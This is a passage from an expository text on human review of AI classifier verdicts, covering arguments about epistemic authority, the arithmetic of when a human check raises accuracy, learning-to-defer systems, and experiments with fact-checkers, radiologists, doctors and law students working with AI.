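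A threshold and an error limit apply only to the classifier version and prompt that the laboratory tested. The laboratory can keep a private set of cases with known answers, run every new version on it before use, and compare the old and new verdicts case by case. It also needs to monitor the classifier after launch, because changes in the patients or the equipment will not show up in the stored cases.

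## When a human judgement adds anything to the classifier's

A laboratory may know from testing how much more accurate its classifier is than its reviewers, how reliable its confidence scores are, and where it tends to go wrong. The laboratory still has to decide what a reviewer should do when she disagrees with the classifier about a case. Philosophers have long argued over whether someone in her position should give her own opinion any weight. Much of that argument depends on quantities that a laboratory can measure.

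### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the strictest answer, preemptionism, under which the authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. She adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her view, people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

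An authority need not be a person. Zagzebski includes satellite navigation systems and, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thermometers. The review adds that this kind of deference cannot depend on what the authority concludes, so if the authority had reached the opposite conclusion, the person deferring should have believed that instead. A human reviewer who accepts a classifier's verdict only when it looks plausible to her is therefore not deferring in Zagzebski's sense.

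The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz first made it about an investor who takes an expert's advice on selling shares, and Keren sets out the steps in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. In the earlier two-category example, the classifier is right on 95% of cases and the reviewer on 80%. They disagree on 23 cases per hundred, and the classifier is right on 19 of those. If the reviewer always follows the classifier, she is right on 95% of cases. If she overrules it in a randomly chosen fifth of the disagreements, she corrects 0.8 errors per hundred cases on average and introduces 3.8, so her accuracy falls to 92%, and it falls further the more often she overrules the classifier in this way.

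The weak point is the phrase "chosen at random". A reviewer who could tell which 4 of the 23 disagreements she was right about would reach 99% accuracy. Raz's investor can't tell which disagreements he is right about, because he knows only that the expert is right more often than he is.

Keren accepts preemption but doubts that this argument supports it for beliefs. An investor must sell the shares or keep them, whereas a believer can also suspend judgement. If the reviewer in the example reached a conclusion only when she and the classifier agreed, she would reach 77 conclusions and one would be wrong, an error rate of 1.3% instead of 5%. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that how often to do so depends on how much worse a false belief is than no belief.

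Her reply only partly answers the objection, because a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low doesn't take the reviewer's disagreement into account. A laboratory that can order another test can use that disagreement to decide when to retest, although it would retest 19 correct verdicts to catch 4 wrong ones. When no further test exists and the patient needs treatment, the reviewer is again in the same position as the investor.

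Keren also objects that a classifier can be more accurate than the reviewer and still not accurate enough to believe. A classifier that picks the right one of 184 tumour subclasses 40% of the time would beat a reviewer who manages 30%, but neither verdict would be worth believing. Zagzebski accepts this point.

### Weighing the verdict with everything else

On the total-evidence view, the authority's verdict is one weighty reason among others. Lange argues for this view by taking three standard objections to preemption and claiming that AI makes each of them worse:

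- An authority can miss something that the other person knows. An AI's strong record encourages users to assume that it has already considered whatever they have noticed.
- People can become stuck in a community that trusts a bad authority. AI can shape what its users see, and it does not hesitate or show doubt in ways that would alert them.
- Someone who gives up her own reasons should get the authority's reasons in exchange. A doctor who adopts an unexplained verdict ends up with a diagnosis that she cannot support.

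These objections vary in strength against a narrow classifier. The worry about closed communities applies much more to systems that choose what people read than to a tumour classifier. A calibrated score also signals doubt, often more reliably than a colleague's hesitation. The lack of reasons matters when a doctor has to explain a diagnosis, but it does not make the diagnosis less likely to be right. The serious objection is that the classifier may be missing information, because a reviewer who has that information can be right when the classifier is wrong.

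Lange's rule is to defer by default, with exceptions for unvalidated domains, recurring errors, rival authorities and evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. When a user has such evidence, Lange suggests giving it to the AI and asking again, or weighing it against the AI's verdict. The first option works with a language model but not with a classifier that accepts only an image. The rule sets no weight for the reviewer's information. Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions for authority, though he allows that rigorously validated medical imaging systems come close.

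Lange builds on the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who has argued that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. As Lange describes it, Hauswald's account is functional, meaning that something is an authority if it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, so an AI might qualify even if it has no beliefs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, places Hauswald among those who revise concepts designed for people to fit AI. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposite view, that AI cannot have genuine expertise however accurate its predictions are. This disagreement matters little to a reviewer, because a classifier can deserve deference without being an expert, in the same way that a nurse who has felt a patient's forehead should still trust the thermometer's reading.

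The best reply from defenders of preemption is Grundmann's argument, in *Preemptive Authority*, that an expert's judgement sets aside only the layperson's reasons within the expert's domain. He compares this to learning that red light is shining on some objects that look red. Their appearance is then useless as evidence of their colour, though they may still be red. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an expert's belief has this effect because it typically results from a better evaluation of the evidence that the layperson has, so weighing that evidence again would count it twice.

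Grundmann also argues that expertise is relative to a method. An astrophysicist is better than other people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it has appeared. By the same reasoning, a methylation classifier may be far better than a pathologist at interpreting methylation data, but it is no authority on whether someone mixed up two samples. Her knowledge of a mix-up therefore still counts, but her impression of which tumour type the data suggest adds nothing to the classifier's judgement.

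The reply depends on the expert having considered everything that the layperson has. Grundmann says this is typical of human experts, but it is often false of classifiers, which may receive only a single image. This is easier to check for a classifier than for a human expert. A patient may not know what her doctor took into account, but a reviewer can usually find out exactly which data the classifier received, even if nobody can explain how it used them.

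Once both sides make these allowances, they largely agree that a reviewer should override a classifier more accurate than she is only if she knows something relevant that it lacked. They still disagree about whether her own reading should get a little weight, which depends on whether counting it produces more right answers.

### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose the classifier is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer looks at every verdict, turns a share *c* of the wrong ones into right ones, and replaces a share *o* of the right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by:

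change = *ec* − (1 − *e*)*o*

The formula holds for any number of categories, because replacing one wrong verdict with another leaves accuracy the same. Here are the results for 2,000 cases if the reviewer corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct verdicts:

| | Classifier 95% accurate | Classifier 80% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong verdicts | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 40 | 160 |
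| Right verdicts | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Right verdicts spoiled | 95 | 80 |
| Accuracy after the check | 92.25% | 84% |

The same reviewer lowers the better classifier's accuracy by 2.75 percentage points and raises the weaker one's by 4 points. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the better classifier leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to wrongly overturn.

Setting the change to zero gives the error rate above which a check helps:

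*e* > *o* / (*c* + *o*)

For this reviewer it is 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, she must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, and 99 times as likely if it is wrong on 1%.

A laboratory can apply this test by counting overrides. Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more of the classifier's verdicts than they make wrong. In the table, the reviewer corrects 40 of the better classifier's verdicts and makes 95 wrong, so review lowers accuracy. With the other classifier, the reviewer corrects 160 and makes 80 wrong, so review raises it. The laboratory needs an independent ground truth to tell which overrides were right.

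The relevant error rate is the classifier's rate on the cases under review. The earlier classifier is wrong on 1% of the 70% of verdicts it is most confident in, and on 15% of the rest. If the same reviewer checks everything, the overall error rate rises from 5.2% to about 7.9%. If she checks only the uncertain 30%, it falls to about 4.7%. This assumes she spots errors equally well on uncertain cases and others, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for the classifier may be hard for her too.

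### Costs and unequal harms

Reviewers' time also costs money, so a check should improve accuracy by enough to cover its cost. Suppose each review costs $20 and each wrong verdict costs $1,000 on average. Then the check must raise accuracy by at least 2 percentage points. The reviewer in the table achieves that only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 16% of cases. Between 11% and 16%, her work improves accuracy but costs more than it saves.

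The formula treats all errors as equal, but a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the classifier clears 1,000 patients, 5 of whom have cancer. A reviewer calls back 2 of those 5, along with 50 healthy people. Accuracy falls by 4.8 points. But if a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she prevents 200 units of harm and causes 50. The check is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 25 times as bad.

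Now suppose she reviews 1,000 cancer verdicts, of which 800 are correct. She dismisses 80 of the 200 false alarms and 40 of the 800 cancers. Accuracy rises by 4 points, but she prevents 80 units of harm and causes 4,000. With these figures, the clinic should let a reviewer add a warning but not remove one. The clinic also needs capacity for the extra follow-up, since she recalls 52 people to find two cancers.

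### Broken legs

The clearest reason to override a better predictor is knowing a decisive fact that it doesn't take into account. The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the example of a formula that predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it is excellent.

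A broken leg in this sense is a specific fact that the predictor lacked and that would nearly settle the question. Another person can usually verify it, unlike a general feeling that the verdict looks wrong. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept its use. Lange makes an exception for evidence that the AI did not consider, and Grundmann could treat a broken leg as evidence that the authority never evaluated.

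Overriding the classifier only for such facts can produce better results than a thorough check. Suppose a classifier with two categories is right on 9,500 of 10,000 cases. In 100 cases the reviewer knows a decisive fact, and the classifier is wrong in 90 of them. If she overrides it only in those 100 cases, she corrects 90 errors and introduces 10, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.8%. She corrects only 18% of the classifier's errors, compared with 40% in the earlier example, but she reverses about 0.1% of its correct verdicts instead of 5%.

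The gain disappears if she is less strict about what justifies an override. Suppose she also overrides the classifier in 200 cases that have an odd but irrelevant feature. The classifier is right in about 190 of these, so accuracy falls to about 94%. Meehl and his colleagues warned that people find far too many exceptions of this kind, and experiments with reviewers can show how often they do. A laboratory can reduce these errors by listing in advance the facts that justify an override, as the Heidelberg team did for tumours with the paired chromosome loss.

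### Testing whether experts know something extra

A reviewer may have useful information without being able to name it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for such information and tried it on emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract to hospital. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

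The doctors' rival was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a simple formula that uses nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. These were the results for the doctors and for three possible thresholds:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
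|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score could have sent more patients home than the doctors did while missing only slightly more of those who needed care. To find out whether the doctors nevertheless knew something that the score left out, Alur and colleagues did the following:

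1. They paired patients who were the same on all nine characteristics.
2. For each pair, they tossed a virtual coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions.
3. They counted the errors in the resulting set of decisions, and repeated the process 1,000 times.
4. They compared these counts with the number of errors the doctors had really made.

If the doctors knew only the nine characteristics, swapping their decisions on two patients who match on all nine would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. Suppose a doctor admits one such patient and discharges the other, and only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment. Swapping those decisions would add two errors. If swaps add errors much more often than they remove them, the doctors are using information beyond the nine characteristics.

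Among 1,000 pairs of patients identical on the nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' judgements within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2 and made no difference in the rest. A split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The result does not depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and it means that no algorithm restricted to those nine characteristics could capture everything the doctors knew.

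A person can have valuable information that the score lacks and still make worse decisions overall, because she handles the rest of the evidence crudely or inconsistently. The test therefore does not show that doctors should overrule the score. If the extra information is about blood thinners, the hospital would probably do better to add a question about them to the formula than to return the whole decision to the doctor.

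The doctors' decisions could also look better informed than they were because admission can affect the outcome, since a patient already in hospital has more opportunity to receive urgent treatment. This problem is smaller because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the researchers tracked patients who returned after discharge. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

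No two biopsy images are identical, so to apply the test to an image classifier, a laboratory can instead pair cases with the same classifier score, which Alur and colleagues describe as an important special case. A positive result would show that the reviewer adds something to that particular classifier, but not whether she has outside information or has noticed something in the image that a better classifier could learn to use.

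### Information that changes nothing

Even real extra knowledge may be useless in practice. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that a second opinion helps only if it can change what someone does. Suppose a missed disease does harm *M* and an unnecessary treatment does harm *F*. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

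Suppose a classifier puts a patient's probability of disease at 10%. A radiologist's reading would either raise it to 30%, which happens a quarter of the time, or lower it to about 3%. If missing the disease is as bad as treating a healthy patient, the threshold for treatment is 50%, so the reading cannot change the doctor's decision and has no value. If missing the disease is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%, and the same reading leads to treatment when it raises the probability to 30%. Consulting the radiologist then prevents, on average, a fifth of the harm of one unnecessary treatment per patient.

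Shah and colleagues use "boundary regret" to mean the loss from sticking with the classifier's action after hearing the human's opinion. They give a computer-checked proof that average boundary regret equals the value of asking the human.

Another test used chest X-rays, with one classifier and 25 combinations of five radiologists and five conditions. The radiologists' readings improved the classifier's predictions considerably. When a false positive and a missed case were equally bad, more informative readings also tended to be more useful for decisions in all 25 combinations. When a false positive was five times as bad as a missed case, 18 of the 25 combinations had no case where the reading would have changed the best action. Even among the 10% of cases with the strongest disagreement, the radiologist's reading would not have changed the best action in 97%.

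The benefit of human review depends on which cases a laboratory sends to its reviewers. When the possible errors were equally harmful and the radiologist had time to review a tenth of the cases, choosing those in which she was most likely to change the action for the better raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold raised it by 7.4 points, choosing those in which she was expected to be most informative raised it by 4.6, and choosing at random raised it by 3.9.

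Gains of this size will not carry over to a classifier that is better than its reviewers. A random review of half the cases raised accuracy by about 20 points, which implies that this classifier alone was right on no more than about 60% of cases. The study also counted the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the right answer, which favours radiologists. The mathematical point holds despite both limitations, but it depends on the harms, and a laboratory that misjudges them will send the wrong cases for review.

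### Combining two opinions statistically

A reviewer who is told the classifier's verdict has to decide how much weight to give it. A laboratory can instead record her opinion separately and let a statistical model combine the two. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a less accurate person can still improve the combined judgement. This depends on the gap in accuracy and on how strongly the person's confidence scores correlate with the classifier's among cases with the same correct answer.

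With two categories, their formulas give the following results for a classifier that is 92.1% accurate and a person who is 76.0% accurate:

| Combination | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier alone | | 92.1% |
| Classifier and person | 0 | 94.3% |
| Classifier and person | 0.5 | 92.1% |
| Classifier and an equally good classifier | 0.8 | 93.2% |
| Classifier and an equally good classifier | 0.5 | 94.9% |

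If the person's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, she adds 2.2 points despite being far less accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, she adds nothing. A fair comparison should also include a second AI, which may be cheaper than a person. In the table, adding a second classifier that makes very similar mistakes helps less than adding an independent person, but adding one whose mistakes differ more does better.

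Steyvers and colleagues tested their model on 4,800 images of everyday objects, such as boats and ovens, with visual noise added to make them harder to recognise. People and classifiers made different kinds of mistakes, and combining a person with a classifier could beat combining two people or two classifiers. Asking people how confident they were improved the combination further. Pathologists and classifiers reading the same slide may make more similar mistakes than the people and classifiers in this study, so a laboratory would need to measure the correlation between their errors on its own cases.

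A statistical model fitted to past cases gives the reviewer's opinion the weight those cases justify. This is a precise version of the total-evidence view, with a computer doing the weighing. The track-record argument is about reviewers who weigh evidence badly, so it doesn't apply to a well-fitted model. However, fitting the model well requires enough cases with known answers, and there may be too few in rare categories.

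### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have developed systems that decide case by case whether a classifier or a person should give the verdict. They call this learning to defer, where it is the machine that defers to the person. An ordinary confidence threshold considers only how likely the classifier is to be right. A learning-to-defer system also predicts how likely the expert is to be right, and hands over the case if:

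P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right)

Suppose the classifier is 70% confident on a case of a kind that the expert gets right 60% of the time. An 80% confidence threshold would send the case to her, but a rule that compares her accuracy with the classifier's confidence would not. If the classifier is 90% confident on another case and she gets 97% of similar cases right, the comparison rule would send it to her, but the threshold would not. An expert who is less accurate than the classifier overall can therefore still improve the results if she is more accurate on some recognisable group of cases.

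Training such a system requires past cases labelled with both the right category and the expert's verdict. In a common version, the system chooses among the categories and one extra option, "ask the expert". Training raises the score of the right category in every case, and raises the score of the extra option only when the expert was right.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing between the classifier's judgement and the human's can waste information. For example, four equally common diagnoses might depend on two yes-or-no facts. The classifier can detect one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing which of them decides a case does better. A model that receives both facts is always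 right.

Their alternative trains a second classifier that takes the expert's input as extra data. The input can be a verdict, a symptom, a test result or a written report. If the laboratory can consult the expert on only a tenth of cases, the best rule is to choose those where her input should reduce the expected loss most, and to leave out any where it would not help. In their experiments, this method outperformed learning to defer when the expert gave richer information than a verdict. It would suit the bleeding patients well, because the system could request information about blood thinners from the doctor and still make the decision.

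Most learning-to-defer systems assume that an expert's performance doesn't change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A change like this can turn a helpful check into a harmful one. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 12% of cases and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. She raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points if she overturns 5% of its correct verdicts when fresh, but lowers it by 2.2 points if she overturns 8% when tired. Reviewers may also lose skill over years of relying on AI, which would change the calculation more slowly.

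Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the time and the expert's recent record to classify more cases itself when she is likely to be tired. In tests on everyday images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people, it raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with a system that ignored time. Replaying the same people's real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been luck. The method also improved results on chest X-rays, but only with simulated experts whose fatigue the researchers had deliberately exaggerated.

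Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Removing all feedback on whether she had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so a laboratory might get much of the gain from a schedule that sends difficult cases to reviewers when they are fresh. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy changed unexpectedly. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it sends her, so if it stops sending them, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. For fine-grained diagnoses, the laboratory would also need to establish the right answer soon enough to judge her accuracy that day.

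## Experiments in which people check AI verdicts

Whether a check helps depends on how many of the classifier's errors the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct verdicts she wrongly overturns. Researchers can't calculate these numbers from the classifier's accuracy, because both depend on how people respond to advice. They have measured the effect of checking by showing people AI verdicts on cases with known or agreed answers, and comparing the results with those of the people and the AI working separately.

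### Fact-checking with an AI's probability

Agarwal and colleagues used such an experiment to find the best way to divide work between people and an AI, then tested it on new participants. Participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults recruited online judged 30 statements each in July 2024. In the second, another 2,000 judged 40 each that September.

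The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores against the known answers. Participants saw the statement, the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and moved a slider to rate how likely the statement was to be true. They saw the right answer after each classification and earned 35 cents for each correct one.

The researchers summarised how people responded with a single function:

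V(*x*) = P(person classifies the statement correctly | AI's stated probability of "true" is *x*)

The AI's own accuracy at the same point is whichever is larger, *x* or 1 − *x*. If it puts the probability of "true" at 0.2, it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time. The best policy is therefore to automate a case when:

V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Someone who weighed the AI's probability correctly would never fall below this line, because she could always copy the AI's answer. The participants did fall below it when the AI was fairly confident:

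| AI's probability of "true" | AI alone | Person shown the probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

The two lines crossed at 0.33 and 0.69. The AI alone did better outside that range, and people did better within it. The researchers therefore predicted that the best system would automate cases in the two outer ranges and give people those in the middle, along with the AI's probability.

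These were the results in the second stage:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

The figure for the AI alone comes from its calibrated probabilities. In the last two rows, participants judged only the uncertain statements, and the researchers added the AI's expected accuracy on the others.

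Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and a human check of every statement by 2.6. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be luck. Nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to the person or the AI, whichever was more likely to get it right.

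The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined each participant's answer with the AI's probability. It reached 75.3%, about the same as selective automation, so combining the two in a more elaborate way would have gained almost nothing here.

AI advice is still worth having when automation is not allowed, since it raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points. The advice did not need to be precise, as accuracy was 72.5% even when the advice had only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true".

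### Overconfidence or distrust

A reviewer who gives the AI's verdict too little weight may distrust the AI or trust herself too much. To separate these explanations, the researchers used the statements people judged without AI to estimate how good those people's own evidence was. They then worked out how far people should have shifted their judgements in response to that evidence and to the AI's verdict, and compared this with how far people did shift them.

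Overconfidence caused most of the loss in accuracy. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the neglect of the AI and 2.2 for weighing everything perfectly. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it depends on a model in which everyone combines evidence by the same rule. The raw answers also show overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false, even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

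People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 0.5. This drop in effort had only a small effect on the quality of their own evidence, so it may not be the main danger of AI advice.

These findings suggest that telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may not be enough. The participants already gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight, but they lacked a realistic idea of how often they were wrong themselves.

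### What happens as the AI improves

V(*x*) describes people, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a better AI without running the experiment again. They kept the first-stage curve and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements:

| AI | AI decides all | People decide all, with AI's probability | Best mixture | Share left to people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
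| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, having people check every statement was projected to raise accuracy slightly, but it lowered accuracy slightly in the second stage. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the same check would lower accuracy by 3.4 points, increasing errors by a quarter. Under the best mixture of human and AI decisions, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of those statements lie near the edge of the range where people do better, so who decides them makes little difference to accuracy.

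The projection assumes that people would treat a 0.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol the same way they treated a 0.6 from GPT-4o. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People may defer more to an AI they know is better, in which case the check would do less harm. But statements that leave an AI with web search uncertain are probably harder than those that left GPT-4o uncertain when working from memory, so people's accuracy on them might be below 62%. Wrong labels also account for many of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, so the figures for the AI are too low.

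The participants were laypeople who spent less than a minute on each statement, and those working without AI scored only a few points above the 65% or so they would have got by answering "true" every time. A professional fact-checker would have a different V(*x*), so a laboratory would need to measure its own reviewers' curve before using this method. It could do so from ordinary records of cases in which reviewers saw a calibrated probability, if it later learned the right answers.

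### Radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals use AI advice, with 227 radiologists and 324 old chest X-ray cases from Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, and the image with both. The AI was an academic system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and its only input was the image.

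The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average performance did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their average performance by only about 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated it as independent evidence, even though both came largely from the same image. A faint shadow could therefore count twice, once in the radiologist's reading and again in the AI's probability.

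The first mistake seems to differ between radiologists and the lay fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues describe both groups with the same formula:

log-odds of the conclusion = *b* × log-odds from the AI + *c* × log-odds from one's own evidence

If the two sources are independent and both answers are equally common beforehand, *b* and *c* should both be 1. Suppose the AI gives odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is true, and a person's own evidence gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is false. The estimated weights then lead to these conclusions:

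| | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on self (*c*) | Probability of "true" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct weighting | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| Lay fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 36% |

Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers would end up just on the correct side of 50% if they stopped overrating their own evidence, while the radiologists would get there only if they gave the AI more weight. This may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. Two experiments that differ in so many other ways can't establish this, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

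*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data using 15 kinds of finding, many of them rare. On this broader measure, accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their record also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in how well the two matched. The association is small, but it fits the fact-checking result, since a reviewer who knows how often she is right can better judge when to defer to the AI.

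The radiology team reached much the same conclusion about policy as the fact-checking team. Given how radiologists used the AI's advice, the best system would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its output. If radiologists could learn to combine the advice correctly with their own judgement, the best system would send many more cases to radiologists with AI help.

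Every figure in this experiment measures agreement with the average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists. Like other panel standards, this one probably favours the human readers. The specialists also saw the clinical history, which the AI did not. The AI's true lead may therefore have been larger, in which case the readers lost more accuracy by failing to benefit from it.

### Doctors and law students who did better

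Other professionals have come much closer to the AI's own performance. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors could consult the AI from the start. Others first wrote down their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI replied with its own assessment and a comparison with theirs.

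Doctors scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. The AI's score came from only 30 answers, five for each case, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they were equally good.

These percentages are based on marks out of 19, not on the share of diagnoses that were correct. Two doctors marked each answer, giving points for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed right answer, so a doctor could gain points by copying good items from the AI's list without reaching a better diagnosis. However, when doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI, the part of their score covering the final diagnosis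 and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In the trial, the developers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. An AI that has already read a reviewer's opinion is less likely to catch her mistakes, so a hospital would do better to withhold the doctor's opinion until the AI has given its own.

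*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines a task that involves more searching than interpretation. A court can grant a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but it must first check that the claim meets legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement and links its answer to the relevant quotation or table in the file.

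Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used the assistant, which made students 26% faster on the average requirement and raised their accuracy by 5.3 points. The table also gives the accuracy that a reviewer would get by approving everything, calculated from the number of defects:

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Approving everything |
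|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Students with the assistant scored higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, as a useful human check should, but the margins were only one to three points and not statistically significant. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because defects were rare. The court wants to solve the problem of careless approval, yet a reviewer who approved every claim would have scored as well on average as the students with AI.

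The number of defects found is more informative. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint had asked for, while students alone caught 11, a difference large enough to matter to a court. Students with the assistant also caught 9 of the 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, compared with 8 for students alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

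The correct answers in this study were the majority view of three law students, who followed detailed guidelines and took about 14 minutes per case. These answers are more reliable than a panel's opinion of an X-ray, because anyone can open the file and see whether a date appears in it, but they are not an independent ground truth.

This difference may explain why checking worked better in the court study than in radiology. Students who doubted the assistant could follow the link and read the passage, which is much quicker than finding it themselves, while radiologists who doubt an AI's probability can only look again at the image they have already interpreted.

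### Results across hundreds of experiments

The best-known meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI is by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

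The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people working with AI usually outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better to begin with, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better. The average loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because people were learning to use AI better.

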